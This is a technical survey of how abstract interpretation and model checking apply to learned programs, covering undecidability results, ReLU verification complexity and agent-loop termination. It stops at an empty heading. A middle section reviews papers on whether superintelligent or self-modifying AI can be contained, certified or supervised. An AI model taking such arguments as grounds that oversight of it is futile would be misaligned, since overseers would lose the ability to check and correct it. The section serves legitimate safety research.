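# Proving properties of machine-learned programs by abstract interpretation and model checking, despite undecidability

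## What counts as a program, a property and a proof

Formal verification is the study of how to prove that programs behave as they should. A program is a finite list of exact instructions for a machine, and the proof must cover everything the program could do on every input it might receive. Two methods automate much of this work. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, computes an estimate that includes all the program's possible behaviour, and perhaps more, then checks that the estimate contains nothing bad. Model checking explores the situations a program can reach, one after another. Clarke and Emerson invented it in the early 1980s, as did Queille and Sifakis independently.

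No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem), and Rice's theorem extends this to every other non-trivial question about what programs do. Engineers still routinely prove properties of particular programs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that engineers in aviation use a tool named Astrée to check that programs of up to a few million lines contain no run-time errors, such as arithmetic faults or invalid memory accesses. Machine learning has since produced programs that no person wrote, and researchers have begun to apply the same methods to them.

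### Three kinds of learned program

A learned program is a program that machine learning produced. The term covers a trained neural network, a system that runs such a network in a loop, and source code that a model wrote.

A trained network on its own is a long arithmetic formula. Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, writes a small one as thirteen lines of ordinary code. The code reads two numbers and computes weighted sums of them (one is −0.31 times the first input plus 0.99 times the second, minus 0.63). It replaces any negative result with zero, does the same again with new weights, and returns one of two labels depending on whether the last number is below 30. The weights come from training. No line jumps back to an earlier one, so each line runs once on any input and the program always finishes.

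Many systems run a network repeatedly. A controller in a vehicle reads its sensors, runs the network to choose an action, and reads the sensors again after the action has changed the environment. The controller and environment together form a closed loop. A text generator runs a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The generator picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special end symbol. An agent is a text generator with tools. The surrounding program carries out any search or command specified in the model's output, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

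Source code written by a model is an ordinary program in Python or C, and it may contain loops. A verifier can treat it exactly as it would treat a programmer's code, without analysing the network that wrote it.

### Why the loop matters

A loop can run forever, and the exit from a learned loop often depends on the network's output, so termination is not guaranteed. This is true even for a text generator whose end symbol always has some chance of coming up. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) constructs a small model in which the probability of the end symbol at step *t* is 1/(eᵗ + 1). This probability is never zero, but it shrinks so fast that the generator has only about a 0.70 probability of ever stopping. If the probability shrinks more slowly, as 1/(*t* + 1), the generator stops with probability 1.

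Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer. Du and colleagues proved that sampling from any transformer of fixed depth ends with probability 1. The network's internal values stay within a bounded range however long the text grows, so the probability of the end symbol never drops below some positive number ε. The chance that sampling continues beyond *n* steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as *n* grows. The theorem puts no useful limit on the length of a run, because ε may be very small.

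It also assumes that the generator draws from all the tokens. Common methods draw only from the most probable ones, or take the top one each time ("greedy" decoding). In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that such methods can generate endless text from a model whose text always ends when all the tokens are available. They built a network that ranks the end symbol last at every step, so a method that discards even one token never picks it.

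That network is artificial, but trained models also get stuck. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models and counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 units of text occurred at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its answers, while its larger teacher model looped in 4%. Because the answers were finite, these counts show a tendency to repeat but cannot establish that any run would have lasted forever.

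For agents, the trouble lies in the code around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in the open-source project bisheng that continues as long as the model's reply contains another tool call. Each web search adds to the message history sent back to the model, and the loop has no limit on the number of rounds. The researchers' scanning tool raised 74 warnings across 6,549 agent projects. They read the code by hand and confirmed 68 of the warnings, in 47 projects.

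### States, steps and invariants

The remaining terms are easiest to learn from a system smaller than an agent, such as the lift in Merz's *An introduction to model checking*. Passengers may call the lift to any floor where it is not already standing. When it is moving, it arrives at the next floor up or down. If someone has called it to that floor, it stops there, which cancels the call. When it is standing still, the controller checks for calls further along in the current direction, then in the opposite direction. If there are none, the lift stays where it is.

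A state is a complete snapshot of the system at one moment. For the lift, it consists of the floor, whether the lift is moving and which way, and the pending calls. A transition system consists of a set of states, some of them initial, and the steps between them. A run starts in an initial state and follows the steps, and a state is reachable if some run arrives at it. Learned programs can be described the same way. In a text generator, the state is the text so far, and adding a token is a step.

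A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues explain in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that a specification for a network usually pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. Merz's specification for the lift requires that the lift never leaves the range of floors, never passes a floor with a pending call, and eventually serves every call.

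In a building with four floors, "the lift is between floor 1 and floor 4" is an invariant, meaning it is true in every reachable state. One way to prove this is to check each of those states. The model checker Spin checked the first two parts of the specification this way, going through 6,151 states in 0.38 seconds. Five floors required 35,721 states and six required 194,556, so the amount of computation grows quickly as floors are added.

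The other way is to reason about single steps. If a condition holds at the start, and no step leads from a state that satisfies it to one that does not, then it holds throughout every run. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* calls such a condition an inductive invariant. The floor condition alone is not inductive. It allows a state in which the lift is at floor 4 and moving up, although no run reaches that state, and the next step from there would take the lift to floor 5, which violates the condition.

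The remedy is to add the clause that whenever the lift is moving, some pending call lies ahead of it. Suppose the lift leaves floor *f* going up, with a call pending at a higher floor *g*. It arrives at *f* + 1, which exists because it is no higher than *g*. If there is a call at *f* + 1, the lift stops and the new clause no longer applies. If there is none, the call at *g* is still ahead. A lift at rest sets off only towards a call, new calls cannot make the clause false, and the argument for going down is the same. If the lift starts at rest on a real floor, this completes the proof, which covers infinitely many runs and buildings of any height. In practice, the hard part is finding the extra clause.

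### Safety and liveness

A lift that never moves satisfies the first two parts of Merz's specification. Only the third part, that every call is eventually answered, excludes it. The first two are safety properties (something bad never happens), and the third is a liveness property (something good eventually happens).

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction between safety and liveness exact. It treats a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A run that stops is treated as repeating its final state forever. A property *P* is a safety property if every sequence outside *P* has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a sequence in *P*. *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into a sequence in *P*.

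Suppose someone replaces Merz's controller with one that always goes to the nearest call. Passengers on floors 3 and 4 can now keep the lift moving between them while a caller on floor 1 waits forever. Even after a year, the wait does not yet violate the specification, because the lift might still come. By contrast, a lift that goes past the top floor violates its specification at that instant.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program returns the right answer" combines "it never returns a wrong answer" with "it eventually returns one". Proving the safety part uses an invariant, while proving the liveness part uses a ranking function, a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever.

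Termination is the standard liveness property. It guarantees that a program eventually stops, but that may take a billion years. Lamport points out in *Session 9 Liveness* that "stops within a billion years" is a safety property, since a finite part of the run can show that it failed. A bound also makes termination easy to prove for loops that call a learned model. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves in three sentences that an agent loop capped at *T* rounds halts within *T* rounds, for any input and any model output, even a hostile one. A counter rises by one each round, and the loop stops unconditionally when the counter reaches *T*. The proof requires no knowledge of the network, but it assumes that each round finishes.

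Many agent projects lack such structure. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites a survey by Wei in which 42 of 70 open-source agent projects used some form of the unstructured loop. Wei's alternative is a fixed graph of tasks, each with a time limit and a limited number of retries. The total running time is then at most the sum, over all tasks, of the time limit multiplied by one more than the maximum number of retries. This bound ensures that the loop stops, but its answer may be wrong. *Bounded Loops* points out that every retry gives the automatic check on a task's result another chance to accept a wrong one. If a check passes 5% of wrong results, at least one of five independent wrong results will pass about 23% of the time.

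### Proved, refuted, unknown

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly for every input. For example, whether a lift with finitely many states can leave its range of floors is decidable, because a search through the states must end. A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Whether a program halts is semi-decidable, because running the program will confirm that it halts if it does, but will go on forever if it doesn't. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Halting is also undecidable, but this only rules out an algorithm that works for all programs, so it can still be possible to prove that a particular program halts.

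A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it proves every property that holds. No tool can be automatic, fully general, sound and complete all at once. Formal methods are supposed to keep soundness, so designers give up something else, and Urban and Miné describe the options. Some tools need a person to help with the proof, some accept only a restricted class of programs, and some are incomplete, so they sometimes raise a false alarm about a correct program or fail to finish.

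A verifier can therefore return three answers. "Proved" means that no run violates the specification. "Refuted" should come with a counterexample, a concrete input or run that violates it. "Unknown" covers everything else, including timeouts, which also happen with methods that are complete in principle.

Urban illustrates how "unknown" arises with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35. To make the addition easier, a shopper rounds each price up to a whole euro and gets €16. The true total cannot be higher, so this proves that €20 is enough. A shopper with only €15 can't tell from the rounded total whether the money is enough. A warning that it isn't would be a false alarm, since the true total is €14.20. Rounding up to the nearest half euro takes slightly more work but gives exactly €15, which proves that €15 is enough.

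The theorems rule out a tool that correctly answers "yes" or "no" for every program, but automatic verifiers are still possible because they may decline to answer. Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve, since a tool that always replied "unknown" would be sound. A verifier's usefulness depends on how often it reaches a definite answer on the programs people care about, which can only be determined by measurement.

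### Proof and testing

A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification. If each input of Urban's thirteen-line network is a 32-bit number, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of inputs, and a machine testing a billion pairs a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. One failed test refutes a safety property, but however many tests pass, the property could still fail on an untried input. Testing is even less useful for liveness properties, because simply watching a run for a finite time can never refute them. However long a caller on floor 1 has waited for the nearest-call lift, the lift might still come.

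Warnings from a bug-finding tool are one-sided in the same way. Hou and colleagues' scanner found 68 real faults, but the absence of warnings for most of the 6,549 projects does not prove that their loops end.

A proof covers every run that its model and assumptions allow, and those need as much scrutiny as the proof. University of Trieste's *Lecture 12* (2018) explains that engineers verifying a controller first join it to a model of its environment, and that the result holds only for environments that behave like the model. To verify that the lift answers every call, Merz had to assume that the controller never freezes forever, which is a fairness assumption. Urban and Miné warn that some tools model arithmetic with exact real numbers, while the program rounds. According to lecture notes from the University of Liège, correct behaviour also depends on the processor, the operating system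 and the compiler.

Merz notes that when a model only approximates a system, a successful check does not guarantee that the system is correct, and a counterexample may come from the approximation rather than the system. His model of a lift has no doors, so a proof about it cannot show whether a real lift built to the same design could move with its doors open.

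## Theorems on what no general verifier can decide

### The halting problem

Suppose a programmer has a tool called *halts* that takes the text of any program *p* and any input *x*. It always finishes, and it correctly outputs "yes" if *p* stops on *x* and "no" if *p* runs forever. The programmer uses it to write a program *g*, which takes the text of a program *p* and calls *halts* to find out whether *p* stops when given its own text as input. If the answer is "yes", *g* loops forever, and if it is "no", *g* stops.

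When *g* runs on its own text, *halts* must output "yes" or "no". If it outputs "yes", *g* loops forever, so "yes" is wrong. If it outputs "no", *g* stops, so "no" is wrong. This happens however *halts* works, so no such tool can exist.

Alan Turing published the essential result in 1937, though for the question of whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The logician Martin Davis was using the name "halting problem" by 1952. For each candidate tool, the proof constructs a program that calls the tool and that the tool gets wrong. The proof does not show how often a good tool would fail on the programs people actually write.

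### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability of halting to every non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program returns for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Returns 0 on some input" and "computes the same function as this other program" meet both conditions, so they are undecidable. "Contains an if-statement" is not semantic because it depends on the program's text, and a simple search can decide it.

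The proof is a reduction, meaning it turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. A tool that could tell whether any given program squares its input could also be used to tell whether any program *a* stops on an input *i*. Given *a* and *i*, we can write a program *t* that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result and returns *n*². If *a* stops on *i*, then *t* squares its input, but if *a* runs forever, *t* never returns anything. The tool's verdict on *t* would therefore settle whether *a* stops on *i*. No algorithm can settle that in every case, so the tool cannot exist.

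The argument does not depend on squaring. If a program that never returns lacks the property in question, any program that has the property can replace the squaring step. If the program that never returns has the property, the replacement must be one that lacks it.

### Safety properties are undecidable too

These limits also apply to verifiers that check only safety properties, not termination. Consider the safety property "never outputs a number above 100". A program that runs forever without output has this property. Let *t* be a program that runs program *a* on input *i* and then outputs 101. Then *t* violates the property exactly when *a* stops on *i*, so a tool that decided this property for every program would also solve the halting problem. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, include bounds of this kind among the properties to which Rice's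 theorem applies. The same reduction works for a division by zero or an invalid memory access, with the faulty instruction in place of the final output.

Running a program can confirm that it halts, but can only refute the claim that it is safe. If a program is unsafe, a systematic search over its inputs will find the violation. The search runs the first input for one step, then the first two inputs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, so every input eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Logicians classify such questions by the "there is" and "for every" clauses needed to state them.

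| Question | Exact form | What running the program can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stop on this input? | There is a number of steps after which it has stopped (level Σ1) | "Yes" |
| Is it safe on every input? | For every input and every number of steps, nothing bad has happened (level Π1) | "No" |
| Does it stop on every input? | For every input, there is a number of steps after which it has stopped (level Π2) | Neither |

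Stopping on every input is the hardest of these questions, as two more reductions show. In the first, *t* ignores its own input and runs *a* on *i*, so *t* fails to stop on some input exactly when *a* runs forever on *i*. A method that could always confirm such a failure could therefore confirm that *a* runs forever. Running *a* on *i* confirms that it stops whenever it does, so the two together would decide halting. In the second, *t* takes a number *n* and runs *a* on *i* for *n* steps. If *a* has stopped by then, *t* loops forever, and otherwise *t* stops. Now *t* stops on every input exactly when *a* runs forever on *i*, so by the same argument no method can always confirm that a program stops on every input.

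The asymmetry also limits what can be proved. If a sound proof system with computer-checkable proofs contained a safety proof for every safe program, a computer could search for a proof and a violation in parallel. One of the searches would always succeed, which would make safety decidable. So in every such system, some safe programs have no safety proof.

### Finding a property and checking one

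Cousot and colleagues compare two kinds of tool. An analyser takes a program and returns a property it has, such as "the output lies between 1 and 5". A verifier takes a program and a proposed property and returns "true" or "don't know". Both use properties from a fixed list, and an algorithm can tell whether one property on the list implies another. Cousot and colleagues prove that if the list contains semantic properties and at least one is non-trivial, no analyser or verifier is both sound and complete. For an analyser, completeness means always returning the strongest property on the list that holds.

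Anyone who has an analyser also has a verifier: run the analyser and check whether its result implies the proposed property. If the list is finite, a reasonable verifier also yields an analyser, which tries every property and keeps the strongest one that the verifier proves. ("Reasonable" here includes being able to combine two proved properties into one, if the combination is on the list.)

With an infinite list of properties, converting a verifier into an equally powerful analyser can be impossible. One such list contains "stops on input 0 within *n* steps" for every number *n*, plus one trivial property that all programs have. A verifier can check any of these by running the program for *n* steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the smallest correct *n*, or the trivial property if the program never stops on input 0, and would therefore solve the halting problem.

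This makes precise a difficulty with Merz's lift, where the extra clause was hard to find but took a few lines to check. As long as an algorithm can check each candidate clause, a search through all of them will find a suitable one if it exists, but otherwise may never end.

### Containment and certification of AI systems

Several researchers have used these theorems to argue that people cannot verify or control advanced AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. The paper calls this AI containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which decides whether program *R* will harm people, given the state of the world *D* as input.

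The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) on a given input and harms people if that machine stops. A correct Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate every Turing machine, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

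The theorem about Harm is correct, but the conclusion about containment depends on a demanding definition, under which the control strategy must allow every harmless action as well as block every harmful one. The theorem does not cover an over-cautious strategy that also blocks some harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly infer that the error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful must stay above zero even in the best case. However, the errors can all be refusals of harmless actions, just as a sound verifier errs only by failing to prove true properties.

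Their assumption about simulation is also weaker than it looks, because a program can simulate every Turing machine without ever doing harm as a result. For example, a program might run any machine it receives and display the result as a number, replacing anything above 100 with 100. We can prove that it never displays 101 without knowing which machines stop. Alfonseca and colleagues also hold that deciding whether a program is harmful requires simulating it, but the inductive invariant for the lift covered infinitely many runs without simulating any.

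In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) examines whether any procedure could certify that an AI system meets a formal standard of good behaviour on all possible inputs. For systems that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable by Rice's theorem. For feedforward networks, which pass each input once through a fixed series of layers, it is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, as conjectured, no algorithm can answer every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Agarwal concludes that a procedure can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability (finishing in polynomial time), but not all three.

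Agarwal's other argument concerns evidence. In its simplest example, a system has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Testing *n* inputs always leaves an untested gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If 0.05 lies in a gap, an aligned system and a misaligned one can both have θ in that gap and give identical results on every test. This is a good objection to relying on tests alone, but a verifier can also read θ and compare it with 0.05. Reading a large network's weights is far less informative, but the difficulty then is the amount of computation, which the NP-hardness result already covers.

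Agarwal also tried a sound but incomplete verifier on a small trained network that was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs. The verifier proved this for sub-squares covering up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive on larger ones. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of points, so the property may have been false on the full region, and it is unclear how many of the inconclusive results were due to the verifier's incompleteness.

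### Self-modification, supervisors and self-reference

An AI that rewrites its own code might lose a property already proved of it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into another. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves that program's safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system that eventually stops changing what it computes can have lasting certification.

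That inference goes too far. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always returns a number and never returns 3, and the rule replaces each output *y* with 3 − *y*. The rule makes a program that always returns 0 unsafe. But a program that always returns 1 becomes one that always returns 2, then one that always returns 1 again, and so on, so it is provably safe forever even though it never stops changing. The theorem rules out a method that predicts the rule's effect on every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about the sequence of programs that one system will go through.

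Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. A supervisor capable of auditing a general, self-modifying AI would have to be one itself, so it would need its own supervisor, leading to an endless chain of supervisors. This is much less of a problem if the supervised AI must supply a proof than if the supervisor must judge its behaviour unaided, because a small, fixed program can check a proof step by step. This arrangement is called proof-carrying code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the checker remains fast, but objects that the AI cannot take a safe action if its proof exceeds the permitted complexity.

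In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider AI systems that do the verifying. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. They call it an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

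In the simplest version, a program calls an AI system *A* to determine whether the program always stops. If *A* outputs "yes", the program loops forever. If *A* outputs anything else, the program stops at once. A safe *A* can't output "yes", because that would make the answer false, so the program stops. People who trust *A* can use this short argument to prove that the program stops, but *A* can't output the correct answer. Retraining *A* to handle this program doesn't solve the problem, because the same construction produces a new puzzle for the retrained system.

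The result depends heavily on the definition of AGI, under which a system that fails a single puzzle doesn't qualify, however many other programs it can verify. A person would also fail to predict a program that consulted them and then did the opposite of what they predicted. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to prove human reasoning superior, and they accept that an AI that fails such a puzzle could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. They also speculate that programs that query the AI about themselves may become plausible as AI systems become more general.

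### From every program to this program

Undecidability applies to whole classes of programs. A single yes-or-no question about one program is always decidable, because either an algorithm that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" answers it correctly, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know which one is right. A particular program may also be safe even though its safety can't be proved in a given proof system, but the theorems give no reason to think that any actual AI system is such a program.

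No sound verifier can prove every true property of every program, but this limit does not put any particular program permanently out of reach. If a sound verifier fails to prove a true property of some program, its designers can add that case to a table and get a sound verifier that proves strictly more. Cousot and colleagues use this argument to prove that no best verifier exists for non-trivial semantic properties. Adding cases one at a time is a crude improvement, and each addition needs its own justification.

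Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Alfonseca et al. and Agarwal to support the claim that nobody can guarantee alignment in general. Großmann accepts that the computational limits on verification are worst-case results, which do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but defends worst-case analysis, arguing that a general guarantee must hold in rare cases too. A guarantee about one system should be general in the sense that it covers even that system's rarest inputs, but it does not have to come from a procedure that works on every other system, which is what the theorems exclude.

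The theorems also leave out a developer's freedom to reject any program that lacks a proof and write a different one. A general verifier must handle every program it is given. Compilers for many programming languages already reject every program that might use one type of data as if it were another, including some that would have run correctly, and programmers rewrite the rejected code.

Alfonseca and colleagues reject this escape for superintelligence because, they argue, formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change, they say, must be written in a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The language alone is not a serious obstacle, since engineers regularly prove properties of individual programs written in such languages. The input is a bigger problem. HaltHarm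 is one fixed program, and a developer could understand every line of it, yet no algorithm can decide which inputs will make it do harm, because it runs whatever program it is given as input.

The same applies to an AI agent that can write and run any program. If the agent has permission to delete files, no algorithm can determine, for every program it might run, whether that program will ever delete one. This is true even if the agent's developers have verified its own code.

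Developers can respond by requiring a proof for each new piece of code before it runs, with the drawback that Gumbau Mezquita describes. They can also restrict what any code is able to do. If the surrounding system denies all requests to delete a file, and the code has no other way to delete one, then the code cannot delete files, whatever it computes. The proof only needs to cover the surrounding system, much as the proof for the agent loop with a cap on its rounds held for any model output. This approach works only for properties that a simple mechanism can enforce. It can prevent a deletion, but it cannot make the code return a correct answer, and a permission check cannot test whether an action harms people.

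### The objection that real computers are finite

Unlike a Turing machine, a real computer has limited memory. A deterministic program running on one without outside input has finitely many states, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever. The halting problem for a fixed finite machine is therefore decidable by recording the program's states until it stops or a state repeats.

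In practice there are far too many states to visit. Even 125 kilobytes of memory holds a million bits, which gives 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits. A cleverer method may avoid visiting them all, but not for every program. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a version of their result with a time limit. For any number of steps *T* and any safe, trusted, deterministic AI, they construct a program that does not stop within *T* steps. People can prove this in a few lines, but the AI must output "don't know" if it runs for less than roughly *T* steps. Self-referential puzzles therefore remain a problem for a general verifier even when resources are finite, though other programs may still have short proofs that the AI can find.

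Gumbau Mezquita raises a different objection, in reply to a proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI to machines guaranteed to halt. An algorithm can check a property on any one finite structure, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds on all of them. This follows from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita thinks the wider guarantee is necessary because a self-modifying AI may move between configurations. For a system that stays on known hardware, a proof for that hardware is enough. Proofs that cover every size also exist in particular cases, including the one for lifts in buildings of any height.

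The bound on memory must be real. An agent that can store files on other people's servers is not confined to its own computer's memory, so its developers cannot count only that machine's states. Where the bound does hold, the obstacle is the amount of computation that verification requires. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models have fixed context windows (limits on how much text they can process at once) and finite numerical precision, so they are not fully general computers in the sense that Rice's theorem requires. For these models, Agarwal relies on NP-hardness instead.

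## Theorems on which learned programs can be decided

A single pass through a trained network contains no loop, so it always finishes. Questions about its possible outputs are decidable, although some take an impractical amount of computation. These questions can become undecidable if the network runs repeatedly or reads inputs of unlimited length, but only if its numbers have unlimited precision or the system around it has unlimited memory.

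### One pass through a ReLU network

Most theorems about single passes concern ReLU networks. A ReLU is a neuron that computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, as in Urban's thirteen-line network. The standard question, reachability, is whether some input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies another. If the second set describes the bad outputs, the answer "no" proves a safety property. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the bad outputs those in which a wrong label scores highest.

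Reachability is decidable because each ReLU is either on or off. If its weighted sum is zero or more, it is on and outputs the sum unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network computes a linear function, and the pattern adds one linear inequality per ReLU. Linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether these inequalities have a solution. A network with *n* ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so a program can check them all.

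Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with three ReLUs that outputs the larger of two numbers, using the formula ReLU(*x* − *y*) + ReLU(*y*) − ReLU(−*y*). Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to know whether the output can exceed 1. If *y* is positive, the second neuron is on and the third is off, so the output is (*x* − *y*) + *y* = *x* if the first neuron is on and *y* if it is off. If *y* is 0, the output is *x*. These three cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, and the output is at most 1 in each. But a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off neurons, too many to check one by one.

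No known method avoids this growth in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that reachability is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the evidence is an on/off pattern. In an earlier proof, Katz and colleagues used the input itself as evidence, but did not show that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange closed this gap with a standard result about the size of solutions to linear programs.

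"Complete" means that a fast method for reachability would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The proof turns the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The network receives one number for each variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not *x*" as 1 − *x*. For a clause whose three terms have the values *x*, *y* and *z*, it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y* − *z*), which is 1 if at least one of the values is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The output condition requires these results to add up to the number of clauses. A few more neurons exclude inputs between 0 and 1. For example, ReLU(½ − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − ½) is the distance from *x* to ½, and for inputs from 0 to 1 it equals ½ only at 0 and 1. The network can then meet the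 output condition exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Verifying simpler networks is not much easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights take only three values. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks with a single input and at most four neurons in each layer (width 4). Verification takes polynomial time at width 1, or when the total number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that brute-force enumeration is close to optimal in how its running time grows with the number of inputs.

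All these results concern the worst case, and the proofs use specially built networks. Trained networks may be easier to verify, but *Parameterized Hardness* leaves open which assumptions would make them so. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that exact verification stays hard when random noise is added to the weights, so the hardness does not depend on finely balanced cases. Verification can become harder if the weights are known only to within some tolerance, because unknown weights then multiply unknown inputs and the inequalities are no longer linear. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that the problem is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks without ReLUs and however tight the tolerance.

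### The same network in a loop

A controller runs its network again after every action. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied a width-4 ReLU network that turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, which become its next input. They asked whether any starting point in a given region leads to a given target region, such as a set of dangerous states. How hard this question is to answer depends on the limit on the number of steps.

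| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Written in unary (1,000 is a row of 1,000 marks) | NP-complete |
| Written in binary (1,000 is 1111101000) | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

The notation matters because complexity theory measures running time relative to the length of the problem's statement. In unary, the statement is at least as long as the run, so simulating one run takes polynomial time. In binary, about 50 digits can express a limit of a quadrillion steps. NEXP is like NP, except that checking the evidence may take exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Without a limit, the question is still semi-decidable, because a program can check runs of one step, then two, then three.

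To prove undecidability, Bournez and colleagues build a network that simulates a given Turing machine, so the machine's whole tape has to fit into a few numbers. They use a method that Siegelmann and Sontag introduced in 1991, which writes the symbol 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and the symbol 1 as the base-4 digit 3. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

The network reads the first symbol from the size of this number. If the symbol is 0, the number lies between ¼ and ½, and if it is 1, between ¾ and 1. The formula ReLU(4*x* − 2) − ReLU(4*x* − 3) converts these ranges to 0 and 1. To delete the first symbol, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the digit: 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4. To insert a symbol at the front, it adds the new digit and divides by 4. The gap between ½ and ¾ is essential because the output of a ReLU network is continuous.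 Ordinary binary has no such gap, and 0.0111… equals 0.1000…, so two different tapes would share a number.

One of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the machine's reading head, in reverse order. Another stores the rest of the tape, preceded by a few digits for the machine's internal state. The network moves the head by deleting a symbol from one of these numbers and inserting it into the other. A third number is working space.

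The fourth number rules out starting points that do not represent a tape. A specification normally permits a whole region of inputs, and most points in it contain digits other than 1 and 3. From such a point, the network could otherwise reach the target even though the machine never halts. The fourth number rises above zero when the network reads an invalid digit and never falls again, and the target region requires it to be zero. The network can't round invalid inputs to valid tapes, because a continuous function from such a region to the valid tapes must send every point to the same tape. With the fourth number, the network can reach the target exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine.

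The simulation needs exact arithmetic. Each deletion multiplies any error by 4, so an error of ε grows to about 4ᵏε after *k* deletions. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, enough for 12 tape symbols. With four such numbers the network has at most 2¹²⁸ states, so the question is decidable, but a complete search would be infeasible. The undecidability result still applies to verifiers that model the arithmetic as exact.

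Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the problem becomes easier than NEXP-complete or undecidable if the network never moves two points further apart, because their construction depends on stretching distances by a factor of 4. They proved that with a unary limit, the problem is still NP-complete at width 6 for common smooth alternatives to ReLU, even if the verifier tolerates small errors in the output and so may give either answer in borderline cases.

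### Recurrent networks

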